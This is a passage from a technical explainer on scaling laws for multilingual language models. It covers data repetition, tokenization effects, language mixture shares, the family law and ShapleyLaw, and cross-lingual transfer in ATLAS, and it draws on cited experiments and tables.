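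Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that Chinchilla's formula predicts a loss that goes to infinity as the amount of unique text shrinks to zero, although a model that has learned nothing still has a finite loss. Bryant's alternative levels off at that finite value and can also represent overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text and predicts new text worse.

An experiment by Sedova and colleagues shows how bad repetition can get. They cut French down to 340 million tokens, about as much as a low-resource language might have, and trained models on it in two ways: alone, and in a mixture that was 97.5% English. For comparison, they also trained models on enough French to avoid any repetition. They report perplexity, and its natural logarithm gives the loss per token on French text:

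| Parameters | Ample French | Scarce French alone | Scarce French with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 2.59 | 2.99 | 3.42 |
| 345 million | 1.89 | 2.99 | 2.53 |
| 760 million | 1.75 | 3.35 | 2.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.64 | 3.62 | 2.18 |

With ample French, the loss falls steadily as models get larger. With scarce French alone, it doesn't improve between the two smallest models and then gets worse. The larger models also trained for longer, so size isn't the only possible cause. Judging by the training schedule, the smallest model made about 30 passes over the French text and the largest about 300. The results for Hindi are similar, except that the loss improves once before it worsens. One of the German runs failed completely.

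Mixing in English keeps the loss falling. At 1.3 billion parameters, the mixed model makes only about eight passes over the French, so the improvement may come partly from less repetition and partly from what the model learns from English, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The mixed model still performs much worse than the model with ample French, and the smallest model does worse with English than without it.

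### A stress test with 200 languages

The scaling law in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* had an error of 0.316 on a model with 21 billion stored parameters, and repetition also explains much of this error. The model's training data was 68.7 billion tokens from 200 languages, and the text in all but one of them had started to repeat by the end of training.

The errors were concentrated in the languages with the least text. For a close variant of the law, the error was 0.394 across the 137 languages whose text the model had trained on more than four times, and 0.127 across the 62 with one to four passes. The 137 languages accounted for 95.4% of the total squared error.

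The researchers then replaced each language's token count with effective data, using the same kind of saturation function as ATLAS, and refitted the law to the smaller models. The error on the large model fell from 0.316 to 0.173. A refitted version of Chinchilla's formula had an error of about 0.23 on that model, which was lower than the law's error before the change.

Even 0.173 is five times the error of 0.033 on held-out settings closer to the fitted ones, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. The prediction also worked better when the repetition discount depended on all the parameters the model stores than when it depended only on those used for each token, which gave an error of 0.191. How fast repeated text loses its value seems to depend on the model as well as the text.

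### Token counts, bytes and content

Tokenizers also affect how much usable text a language has, because they split languages differently, and a billion tokens of Hindi may hold less content than a billion tokens of English. Byte counts have a similar problem. The ratio of the bytes two languages need for the same content is called a byte premium. A developer can reduce the number of tokens a text needs by using a vocabulary that suits the language better, but the byte premium comes from the language, its script and the encoding.

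For example, suppose a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content, and that a model learns from the content and not from the number of pieces. Then D tokens are worth only D/2 English tokens, and the data term becomes

B/(D/2)^β = 2^β × B/D^β

With β at 0.4, 2^β is 1.32, so the data term is 32% larger at every size. With three times as many tokens, it is 55% larger. On logarithmic axes, the line for the data term moves up but keeps its slope.

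If one language needs twice as many tokens as another for the same content, a developer can cancel the difference by training on twice as many tokens, which takes twice the computation. This works only while the language has fresh text. If both languages have the same number of unique tokens, the first language's limit on effective data represents half as much content. Its data term is therefore still 32% larger when the loss stops improving, and more training on the same text cannot remove the difference.

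This correction is for developers who apply constants fitted on English to another language. A curve fitted directly to that language's tokens already includes the effect in B.

### Whether word structure makes a language harder

Languages also differ in how they build words. Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it strings together many word parts that each have one meaning. In fusional languages such as English, one ending often carries several meanings. If agglutinative languages were harder to model, more text wouldn't fully make up for the difficulty.

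Arnett and Bergen (2025), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models perform worse on agglutinative languages and tested three explanations. They measured how well tokens match the meaningful parts of words in 22 languages and found no evidence that this accounts for the gap. Overall tokenization quality explained some of it. The gap shrank most when the training sets were the same size after correction for byte premiums. They concluded that a language's morphological type does not make it inherently harder to model, and that the apparent difference comes largely from unequal amounts of training text and from how researchers measure those amounts.

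*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* disputes that conclusion. It re-examines all three tests and argues that each has confounders, so word structure could still matter. If Arnett and Bergen are right, though, much of the apparent difficulty of some languages comes from their smaller training sets.

### Ways to stretch the supply

One option is to fill the gap with code. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced up to half of the English with Python code. Average scores on 19 natural-language tasks didn't drop. They suggest doubling the data with code and then making four passes over it. This gives eight times as many training tokens, and they expect it to perform about as well as eight times as much unique text. They tested this only in English. If it also works for Hindi, the 7.9 billion tokens of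 Hindi in MADLAD-400 would yield 63 billion training tokens, enough for a model of about 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

Looser filtering can also help. In the same study, removing documents with overlapping passages cut about 178 billion tokens to 21 billion without improving test scores, but keeping only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best did improve them. The researchers recommend using filters only on noisy collections, so a developer short of clean text may do better to keep text that a standard filter would discard.

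Machine translation can add far more text. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated educational English web pages into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model matched or beat models such as Llama 3.2 on non-English reasoning tests. They tested only one model size, so the result doesn't show how the value of translated text changes with scale. One reason for caution is that Bansal and colleagues (2022), in a study of translation systems, found that synthetic training text had a worse exponent than human translations. Another is that machine translation is least reliable for the languages with the least text.

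Sedova and colleagues tried a less demanding method that needs only a dictionary. They took 90% of the English training text and swapped words at random for their translations in Wiktionary, aiming to replace 70% of the words. The resulting text is often ungrammatical, but it puts words from both languages in the same context. The models also trained on about 350 million tokens of real text in the other language. The next table shows how many percentage points the swaps added to the average test score in that language, compared with the same mixture without swaps.

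| Parameters | German | French | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 345 million | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 760 million | +1.7 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 2.7 billion | +0.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Sedova and colleagues describe the benefit as growing with model size. It is clearly larger at 760 million parameters than at 345 million, but after that it shrinks in German, French and Hindi. German scores also move by 0.6 to 1.1 points between consecutive saved versions of a model, so many of these gains are close in size to the noise.

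At 1.3 billion parameters, the swaps lower the loss slightly in German and Hindi and raise it slightly in French and Chinese. English scores drop by 1.3 to 3.5 points on average. Restricting the swaps to scientific text, which makes up about 4.5% of the English, avoids most of that drop and gives a similar benefit in German, French and Chinese, but not in Hindi.

Languages that are actually short of text also have short dictionaries. The Swahili dictionary has 4,197 entries, compared with 48,195 for German. With the same 70% target, the method replaced only 30% of the words for Swahili, 13% for Amharic, 8% for Yoruba and 6% for Igbo. At 1.3 billion parameters, swapping words in the scientific text raised the average Swahili score from 48.5 to 50.1, and swapping words throughout raised the Yoruba average from 40.0 to 40.7. Igbo scores fell, and Amharic did best with no English at all. These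 averages come from two or three tests per language. One test has only 100 questions, and the Igbo score on it varied by as much as 16 points between saved versions of the same model.

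## How a language's share of the training mix moves its curve

In Sedova and colleagues' experiment, the mixture that made up for the shortage of French data gave French only 2.5% of the training tokens. Building a multilingual model requires choosing a sampling share, p, for every language, and a larger share for one leaves less for the others. A smaller share raises a language's loss, but it's less clear whether it also slows the language's improvement as the model grows.

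### Effective parameters in translation models

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained over 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, leaving out the vocabulary table. Most learned two language pairs at once: English into German and Chinese, English into German and French, or German and Chinese into English. The weight of a pair, meaning the chance that a training example came from it, ranged from 5% to 100%. Each pair had at least 600 million sentences, so the researchers could leave the amount of text out of their formula:

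L = E + A(p)/N^α

Separate fits of the three constants at each weight gave very different values of the constant A, while the estimates of the exponent and the floor all lay within two standard deviations of each other. That alone is weak evidence that the exponent and floor don't depend on the weight, because a change in one can offset a change in the other with little effect on the fit. But a joint fit, with one exponent and one floor for all eight weights, matched the results almost as well with 10 constants per pair as the separate fits did with 24. Doubling the model size therefore removes about the same fraction of the excess loss whether a pair has 5% or 95% of the training examples.

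The results at the lowest weights are less certain. The largest models hadn't finished one pass over a language pair's text when its weight was 5%, so Fernandes and colleagues extrapolated the training curves of two models per setup from 1 million steps to 2.5 million and used the predicted losses.

Since only A depends on the weight, the cost of a small weight can be expressed as a smaller model. The effective number of parameters, N_eff, is the size of a model trained on one pair alone that would reach the same loss on that pair. Setting A(p)/N^α equal to A(1)/N_eff^α gives

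N_eff = N × [A(1)/A(p)]^(1/α)

The factor in brackets doesn't contain N, so a language pair gets the same effective fraction of the model's parameters at every model size. For translation out of English, that fraction was roughly equal to the pair's weight in the training mix, though pairs with small weights got a larger fraction than their weight. At a weight of 5%, English-to-German performed like a model trained only on that pair with more than 15% as many parameters as the multilingual model. For translation into English, a pair with a 5% weight performed like a single-pair model with more than 30% as many.

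The into-English models produce English for both language pairs, so training on one pair may help the other. A network may also share parameters more easily across several input languages than across several output languages. Fernandes and colleagues leave the question open. Training models to translate several languages into German would help show whether English is a special case.

Similarity between the target languages made no clear difference. Models did about as well on German when it was paired with Chinese as when it was paired with French. With so much text for each pair, a related language may have had little to add. The laws fitted to two pairs also predicted losses well for models trained on three.

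### A law for language families

He and colleagues extended this approach to ordinary language models and added the amount of text. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups. They call the groups families, though the Indic one includes Tamil and three other languages that linguists classify as Dravidian, and Chinese is the only Sino-Tibetan language. Their law is

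L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

Here D is the total number of tokens in all languages, and p is the family's share of them. The part in parentheses is Chinchilla's formula, which gives the loss when the family makes up the whole training set. The last factor raises that loss as the share falls, and γ sets how steeply it rises.

The estimates of γ come from models with 397 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, with each language family's share of the training mix ranging from 25% to 100%. Further runs varied the model size and the number of tokens. On logarithmic axes, the lines of loss against share stayed parallel, so the scaling law uses one γ for each family at every scale.

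Halving a family's share of the training mix multiplies its loss by 2^γ. Loss rises by 4.8% for the Germanic family (γ = 0.068) and by 9.5% for the Indic group (γ = 0.131). The next table also gives the rise when five families have equal shares, compared with training on one family alone.

| Family | γ | Rise when share halves | Rise at one-fifth share, predicted | Measured, 85 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
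|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.068 | 4.8% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| Romance | 0.080 | 5.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Slavic | 0.094 | 6.7% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 0.109 | 7.8% | 19.2% | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Indic | 0.131 | 9.5% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 27.3% |

The measured penalties barely differ between the two models, although one is 14 times larger. This is good evidence that a smaller share doesn't slow the gains from a bigger model, at least in this range. The formula underestimates nine of the ten measured penalties, by up to four percentage points, perhaps because a one-fifth share lies below the range used to fit γ.

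The ranking of the families is also uncertain, because γ describes the total loss, including the floor. In the full fit, the floor makes up about 60% of the Germanic loss and almost none of the Indic loss. Halving the share raises excess loss alone by about 12% for Germanic and 9.5% for Indic, which reverses their order. An Indic floor near zero is no more believable than the Swahili floor of zero in ATLAS, so neither ranking is very reliable.

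### Choosing the shares

The same formula gives a recipe for dividing up the training mix. A developer decides how much each family matters, w, and looks for the shares that minimize

w₁L₁\*p₁^(−γ₁) + w₂L₂\*p₂^(−γ₂) + …

where L\* is a family's loss when it has the whole training set to itself and the shares add up to 1. At the best mixture, moving a sliver of share from one family to another gains nothing. The marginal benefit, wL\*γp^(−1−γ), must therefore be equal for all families. Because every γ is small, the exponent is close to −1, and each family's best share is approximately

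p ≈ wL\*γ / (sum of wL\*γ over all families)

The token shares depend heavily on how each family's loss is weighted. With equal weights, Indic gets only 12% of the tokens, mainly because its loss per token is low. He and colleagues also divided each family's loss by L\*, which cancels that effect and makes the shares roughly proportional to γ. Indic then gets 30% and Germanic 13%. Since L\* drops out, these shares should be the same at every scale.

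They tested the recipe by calculating shares from models with 85 million parameters and using them to train models with 1.2 billion. Lower totals are better:

| Mixture | Sum of the five losses | Sum of losses divided by L\* |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.236 | 5.946 |
| Shares proportional to available text | 9.108 | 5.982 |
| Shares proportional to the square root of available text | 9.190 | 5.970 |
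| Shares calculated from the small models | 9.104 | 5.904 |

The calculated shares came first on both measures, but they beat text-proportional shares by only 0.004 on the plain sum. Shares calculated from the 1.2-billion-parameter models themselves gave a plain sum of 9.101, so the small models were nearly as good a guide. With the constants from the full fit, the formula predicts that equal shares beat text-proportional shares by about 0.05 at this size, but in the trained models text-proportional shares won by 0.13. The formula is a decent guide to roughly how much each family needs, but it can't reliably rank mixtures this close together.

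The best language shares may also change with scale. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes them as sensitive to dataset size and to interactions between languages.

### How much of the penalty is just less text

When the total is fixed at 50 billion tokens, the model trains on only 10 billion tokens from a language family with a one-fifth share. The share penalty therefore reflects both the smaller amount of text in the family's languages and competition from other languages for the model's parameters.

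The constants that He and colleagues published give a rough estimate of the effect of having less text. If a one-fifth share did nothing except replace D with D/5, loss at 1.2 billion parameters would rise by 13% in Germanic, Slavic and Chinese and by 18% in Romance and Indic. Less text could therefore account for the whole measured penalty in Germanic and Romance and for more than half of it in the other three.

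A shortage of text probably doesn't explain the whole penalty, though. If it did, the Romance penalty at 85 million parameters would halve, from about 21% to 10%, between 25 billion and 100 billion total tokens, because a shortage matters less as D grows. But the lines that He and colleagues plotted over that range stayed parallel.

More recent work supports counting each language's own text. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* refitted Chinchilla's formula to its multilingual models and found that using a language's own tokens instead of the total cut the typical error on held-out configurations from 0.155 to 0.095.

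### A penalty that never goes away

The family law also can't be right at very large scale. As N and D grow without limit, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β vanish, and the predicted loss becomes

L = E × p^(−γ)

The fitted Germanic floor is 1.70 when the family makes up the whole training set. The formula raises it to 1.88 at a one-fifth share and to 2.29 at a 1% share. But the floor shouldn't depend on the share, because one-fifth of an unlimited supply of text is still unlimited, an unlimited model has room for every family, and adding Russian to the training set doesn't make German less predictable.

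He and colleagues derived this term by assuming that the p^(−γ) rule, which they had checked on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, holds for arbitrarily large models. They also used the logarithm of the raw loss, without subtracting a floor, to judge whether the curves were parallel. Over a limited range, a penalty on the whole loss can look much like a penalty on only the part above the floor.

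The formula also fails at very small shares. It gives an infinite loss at p = 0, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a finite loss on a language family it never trained on. For example, a model trained on French and Spanish will have learned something useful about German.

### Whether other families matter

In the family law, a family's loss depends on its own share of the mix and not on which other families fill the rest. To test this assumption, He and colleagues fixed Romance at 20% or 50% and varied the balance between Germanic and Slavic. The Romance loss hardly changed. Three other combinations gave the same result, including one that fixed Chinese and varied Germanic and Slavic. But when they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text for one group clearly lowered the other group's loss.

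In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 684 million parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. The first model's training data was 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the second's had the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The second model had a clearly lower loss on Chinese, although the Chinese share was the same. Japanese belongs to a different language family from Chinese but shares many written characters with it.

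This is a counterexample to family independence, although the earlier experiments show that independence is a reasonable approximation for some combinations, such as Chinese with Germanic and Slavic languages. Language family is an imperfect guide to which languages help each other, and a shared script or vocabulary can also matter.

### Splitting the credit between languages

Cao and colleagues replace the family's share with a measure of how much the whole mixture helps a language. The measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the training languages, and the payoff v(S) of a set of languages S is how much training on equal amounts of text from those languages reduces the loss on one target language.

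A language's contribution depends on what the model already trains on. Japanese might help Chinese a lot when there is no Chinese text and only a little when there is plenty. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a language's added benefit over every order in which the languages could join. For language i in a game with K languages, it is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

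where S runs over every set of languages that excludes i, and |S| is the number of languages in the set. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the languages in S come before i.

Suppose the loss on Chinese falls by 5.0 with Chinese text alone, by 2.0 with Japanese alone and by 5.4 with both. Chinese reduces the loss by 5.0 if it is added first and by 3.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.2. Japanese reduces it by 2.0 if added first and by 0.4 if added second, so its value is 1.2. The two values add up to the full 5.4.

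Cao and colleagues turn these values into weights by taking e^(φᵢ − φmax), where φmax is the largest value for that target language. The most helpful language, normally the target itself, gets a weight of 1. In the example, Japanese gets e^(−3), or 0.05. They multiply each language's weight by its share and add up the results to get the aggregate transfer, Θ:

Θ = p₁ × weight₁ + p₂ × weight₂ + …

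L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × Θ^(−γ)

With the weights from the example, a mixture of half Chinese and half Japanese has Θ = 0.525 for Chinese, as if Chinese had a share of 52.5%. If no other language helped, Θ would equal p, and the formula would reduce to the family law applied to a single language.

ShapleyLaw avoids the infinite loss at a share of zero because other languages keep Θ above zero. It still has the permanent penalty because Θ^(−γ) multiplies the floor. Its weights are always positive, so a language can be nearly useless to another but never directly harmful. Cao and colleagues report that they measured no negative Shapley values, but a negative value is unlikely in their game because adding a language adds text without taking any away from the others.

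### Estimating the values from one training run

An exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible set of languages, or 127 models for seven languages and 1,023 for ten. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one model, trained on equal shares of all the languages.

At each training step, text in each language moves the model's parameters in some direction. The approximation measures how closely that direction matches the one that would reduce the loss on the target language, by taking the dot product of the two gradients and multiplying it by the learning rate. The result is positive when the directions agree and negative when they conflict. Summing a language's results over the whole run gives an estimate of its Shapley value.

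For seven languages, the approximate values had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones. Using them left the law's fitting error about the same in English, German and Chinese but more than doubled it in French (from 0.015 to 0.036) and Korean (from 0.009 to 0.023). The exact values appear to carry over from small models to somewhat larger ones. The weights between languages had a correlation of 0.989 across models with 50 million and 243 million parameters.

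### How ShapleyLaw compares with the family law

To compare the two laws, Cao and colleagues held Chinese at 5% of the mix and varied Japanese and Spanish. ShapleyLaw explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese loss. The family law necessarily explained none, because it uses only the Chinese share and so predicts the same loss for every one of these mixtures. The test therefore confirms that Japanese and Spanish have different effects on the Chinese loss, but it gives little indication of how large the family law's errors usually are.

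A better test is whether a law picks good mixtures. Cao and colleagues trained models with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in ten languages, using the shares that different methods recommended:

| Method | Sum of the ten losses |
|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 24.108 |
| Equal shares | 24.440 |
| Shares proportional to the square root of available text | 24.683 |
| Family law | 24.749 |
| Shares of the Common Crawl web archive | 25.491 |

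ShapleyLaw's mixture did best, with a total loss 1.4% lower than with equal shares. It gave English 26% of the tokens and Chinese 20%, but French, Spanish and Malay only 1.5% each. The family law did worse than equal shares. The test put it at somewhat of a disadvantage because it sets shares for whole families, and the ten languages came from eight families, six of which had only one member. Shares based on ATLAS also did worse than equal shares here. Longpre and colleagues found in their own tests that ATLAS predicts loss better than earlier laws, but each law tends to do best in tests designed by the team that proposed it.

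ShapleyLaw's predictions were also accurate for larger models. Cao and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 1.46 billion parameters, then trained four 3.2-billion-parameter models on realistic mixtures. The normalized error ranged from 0.004 in English to 0.018 in Korean.

### The level moves and the slope mostly doesn't

In all three laws, the mixture changes a multiplier but not the exponents for model size and text. Fernandes et al. tested this most directly, letting the exponent vary with the language's weight and finding that it didn't need to. He et al. relied on lines that looked parallel. ShapleyLaw assumes fixed exponents, but its predictions for the 3.2-billion-parameter models would have been poor if the exponents had changed much. Over the tested range, then, a language's share mostly shifts the level of its curve and leaves the slope unchanged. A developer can therefore measure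 how fast a language improves with one mixture and reuse that slope for another.

For larger models, the laws differ on how much extra size makes up for a small share of the training mix. For translation out of English, halving a pair's weight roughly halves its effective parameters, so the model has to be about twice as large, whatever its original size. Under the family law, with the Germanic constants and unlimited text, making up for a halved share takes a model 2.1 times as large at 400 million parameters, but 4.6 times as large at 40 billion. This multiple grows because halving the share also raises the formula's loss floor, which a larger model can't reduce. That growth is probably an artifact, so the constant multiple is the safer guess.

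*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, a recent paper, suggests that the slope isn't completely fixed. Its scaling law lets the exponent for model size change with the number of languages, and lets the benefit of more text depend on model size. Together, these two changes reduced the typical error on held-out configurations by 27%. But they raised it by 13% on the 21-billion-parameter model, so the extra flexibility may have fit patterns specific to the smaller models.

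The biggest gap in the evidence is at small shares. The family law's γ comes from shares of 25% or more, and Fernandes and colleagues tested no share below 5%. In their tests on random mixtures, Cao and colleagues dropped any mixture that gave a training language 1.5 billion tokens or fewer (1.5% of the total) because training became unstable. Swahili's share of ATLAS's multilingual training data was smaller than any of these, at 0.7%.

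## How training on one language helps or harms another

A language with a share as small as Swahili's depends heavily on what the model learns from text in other languages. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when text in one language improves predictions in another, and interference when it makes them worse. Longpre and colleagues measured both, included the results in their scaling law, and reported that transfer improves as models grow. If that holds for languages with little text, those languages could gain more from a bigger model than English does.

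### The bilingual transfer score

The score compares two models of the same size. One trains only on the target language, the one whose loss the researchers want to lower, and reaches a certain loss after d_mono tokens. The other takes half its tokens from the target language and half from a source language, and reaches the same loss on the target after d_bi tokens in total. The score is

score = 2 − d_bi/d_mono

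If the half-and-half model needs 1.8 times as many tokens as the monolingual model, the score is +0.2. Half of those tokens are in the target language, so the source text has replaced 10% of the target text that the monolingual model needed. A score of zero means the half-and-half model needs exactly twice as many tokens, so the source text has neither helped nor harmed. A score of −1 means it needs three times as many, including 50% more text in the target language.

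A positive score means the mixture needs less target-language text to reach the same loss, but it can still need more computation. At +0.2, the half-and-half model processes 80% more tokens than the monolingual one. The mixture would need less computation only if the score were above +1. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) read the published scores off a chart and found a range of −1.6 to 0.5. Mixing in another language therefore makes sense mainly when target text is scarce or when the model has to handle both languages anyway.

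### Measured pairs and estimated pairs

The full matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 pairs counting each language paired with itself. Longpre and colleagues measured only a small part of it directly. They trained a model on a half-and-half mix of two languages for every pairing of English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. The models had 2 billion parameters, and the comparison point was 42 billion monolingual tokens. These 45 models give 90 scores, one in each direction for each pair, although a footnote in the paper gives the number as 80.

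The other 1,300 or so scores are estimates. The researchers took a model trained on 420 languages, continued training it on one language at a time, and recorded how the loss changed in the others. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict transfer scores from these changes. In cross-validation, it explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

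That test covers only the ten languages above, all high- or mid-resource, so the estimates could be much less accurate for Urdu or Pashto. Harmsen's team found a similar problem with their own model, which predicts the published scores for 24 languages from features such as word order. Its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.7 when the researchers held out one language at a time, but at only 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new to the model. The matrix can be downloaded as an open data file, MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), but the file's description doesn't separate measured scores from estimates.

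### Which languages help which

English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Many other results are what a linguist would guess. Longpre and colleagues report that Norwegian gains mostly from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every other language.

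The best source language is often only the least harmful one. Pairs that share a script have an average score of −0.23, which, taken at face value, means that a model trained half on each language needs about 12% more target text than the monolingual one. For pairs that don't share a script, the average is −0.39, or about 20% more text. Across the 24 languages that Harmsen and colleagues examined, English has the highest average score of any source, at −0.005, so English text is roughly neutral overall. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that, in models with 1.1 billion parameters, raising English to as much as 60% of the training data did not harm the other languages, as long as they kept the same number of tokens.

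Language pairs that share a script or a language family tend to have higher scores, and script has the larger effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with the same script share vocabulary entries, so the model can reuse what it has learned about them. But script alone is a poor predictor of a particular pair's score. When Harmsen's team fitted a model using only script, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.14 with the scores.

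English may also do well because of its web text rather than its grammar. Longpre and colleagues think English, French and Spanish probably help so widely because of the quality, variety and quantity of their web text. When Harmsen and colleagues adjusted the scores for script, the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, and how far apart the two languages are in ancestry and geography, Marathi and Filipino replaced English at the top. The top language changed when they reran the analysis, so this isn't a reason to train on Marathi, but it does show that English's lead depends on what the comparison controls for.

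Transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Across all pairs, the correlation between the score from A to B and the score from B to A is −0.11, effectively zero. Pairs that share both script and language family are the exception. French and Spanish have similar scores in both directions, as do Russian and Ukrainian. The scores for Chinese and Farsi differ by direction, as do those for Russian and Vietnamese. Cao and colleagues' Shapley values are also asymmetric, with English contributing strongly to several European languages.

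### Counting other languages as effective data

ATLAS brings transfer into the scaling law by converting all the training text into an equivalent amount of target text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(own text) + τ₁S(language 1) + τ₂S(language 2) + τ₃S(language 3) + τ_other S(all other text)

S is the discount for repeated text. Each weight, τ, is the value of a token in another language as a fraction of the value of a fresh token in the target language. The three languages that appear most often alongside the target in the training mixtures each get their own weight. The fit starts from the transfer scores and adjusts the weights to match the training runs.

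Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Catalan, 40 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.2, and 400 billion of everything else with a weight of 0.01. (These weights are invented.) The effective data comes to 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 billion tokens. If β is 0.4, the data term is 27% lower than with the Catalan text alone. With a trillion tokens of Catalan, the same additional text would lower it by only 0.5%.

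The weights and the transfer scores are closely related. If no text repeats, a half-and-half model has d_bi/2 tokens of each language, so its effective data is (1 + τ)d_bi/2. Setting this equal to d_mono gives

score = 2τ/(1 + τ)

A score of +0.2 corresponds to a weight of 0.11, so nine source tokens help as much as one target token. A negative score corresponds to a negative weight, as if adding source text removed some of the target text.

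When a language has little text, training on other languages can also raise its limit on effective tokens. With the 16-fold ceiling on repeated text, the limit for Swahili is about 12 billion effective tokens. A trillion tokens in other languages, with an average weight of 0.01, would add another 10 billion.

### Testing the rival laws

Longpre and colleagues compared the laws using R², which measures a law's errors on held-out runs against those of a baseline that always guesses the average loss:

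R² = 1 − (law's squared error)/(baseline's squared error)

A law that predicts perfectly has an R² of 1, and a law that does no better than the baseline of always guessing the average has an R² of 0. A negative R² means the law does worse than the baseline. At −0.99, its squared error is about twice the baseline's. The next table gives averages over eight languages in multilingual training.

| Law | Random held-out runs | Largest models held out | New mixtures held out |
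|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's formula | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Family law | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, own text only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, own text and all other text as one group | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Of the laws compared here, only ATLAS predicts the largest models at all well, and only when it counts training text in languages other than the target. Treating all that other text as a single group is enough to reach an R² of 0.89, and weighting the languages separately doesn't improve on that. Separate weights do help with mixtures that weren't in the fitting data, where they raise R² from 0.66 to 0.82.

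The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older laws. Chinchilla's formula counted only tokens in the target language, although most of the text in these runs was in other languages. The family law ignores which other languages are in the mixture, and He and colleagues had fitted it only to larger shares. R² also has no lower limit, so one badly predicted language can pull the average across eight languages below zero. The "largest models" test included runs with 660 million parameters as well as 8 billion.

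A scaling law that predicts loss well can still lead to a poor language mixture. In the ten-language test by Cao and colleagues, the ATLAS-based shares did worse than equal shares, raising the total loss by 3.7%. They gave Japanese 28% of the tokens and Korean 23%, but English and German only 1.5% each.

### Whether transfer improves with model size

In the ATLAS experiments, transfer scores rise with model size and fall as training goes on. Longpre and colleagues give Spanish to Portuguese as an example of a helpful pair and English to Chinese as an example of interference. In larger models, the scores of helpful pairs are modestly higher, and those of interfering pairs are closer to zero. The gap between the two kinds of pair opens early in training and then stays about the same.

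Competition for the model's parameters could explain both trends. Suppose that sharing a model with a second language adds 0.02 to the loss, and that β is 0.4. When the monolingual model's data term has fallen to 0.20, the half-and-half model must get its own data term down to 0.18 to match the monolingual model's loss, which takes 30% more target text. Later, when the monolingual data term is 0.10, the half-and-half model must reach 0.08, which takes 75% more. If a larger model halves the added loss, the figure returns to 30%. The score can therefore fall during training even if the source language is as useful as ever.

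The ATLAS formula can't represent these trends. Its weights are fixed, so when no data is repeated, it implies the same transfer score at every model size and training length.

If the weights do rise with model size, languages with little text should benefit most. For example, a language might have 1 billion tokens of its own in a mixture with 400 billion tokens of other text. If a bigger model raises the weight of the other text from 0.01 to 0.02, the effective data grows from 5 to 9 billion tokens, which lowers the data term by 21%. For a language with 400 billion tokens of its own, the same change lowers the term by 0.4%. The first language would get this gain on top of the usual benefit of a larger model, so its loss would fall faster with model size.

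ATLAS offers little direct evidence that this happens. The pairs it measured at several model sizes all come from the ten high- and mid-resource languages. In the fits to its massively multilingual runs, English has the lowest exponent, but Hindi and Swahili have lower exponents than French, Russian and Chinese, so the languages with the least text don't show the steepest curves. This is a weak test, though, because the fitted floors are uncertain.

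A more direct experiment dates from 2021, when Christina Kim, then in OpenAI's Scholars program, trained models of 3.3 million to 124 million parameters on 26 billion tokens of English, then continued training them on German, Spanish or Chinese. Kim compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch, and calculated how much extra text the models trained from scratch would need to catch up. English pretraining saved the most text in German, less in Spanish and least in Chinese. It helped more in larger models and less as the amount of text in the new language grew, the same two trends that ATLAS found years later.

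Kim also found that, with a fixed amount of Chinese text, models first trained on English improved more with size than models trained from scratch. So transfer from another language can make a language's curve steeper, at least in small models, though this doesn't show that it becomes steeper than the English curve. The order of the three languages is also uncertain, because the Chinese text came from a question-and-answer collection while the German and Spanish text came from general web pages, and because the tokenizer, built for English, was very inefficient for Chinese.

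### Tasks never seen in a language

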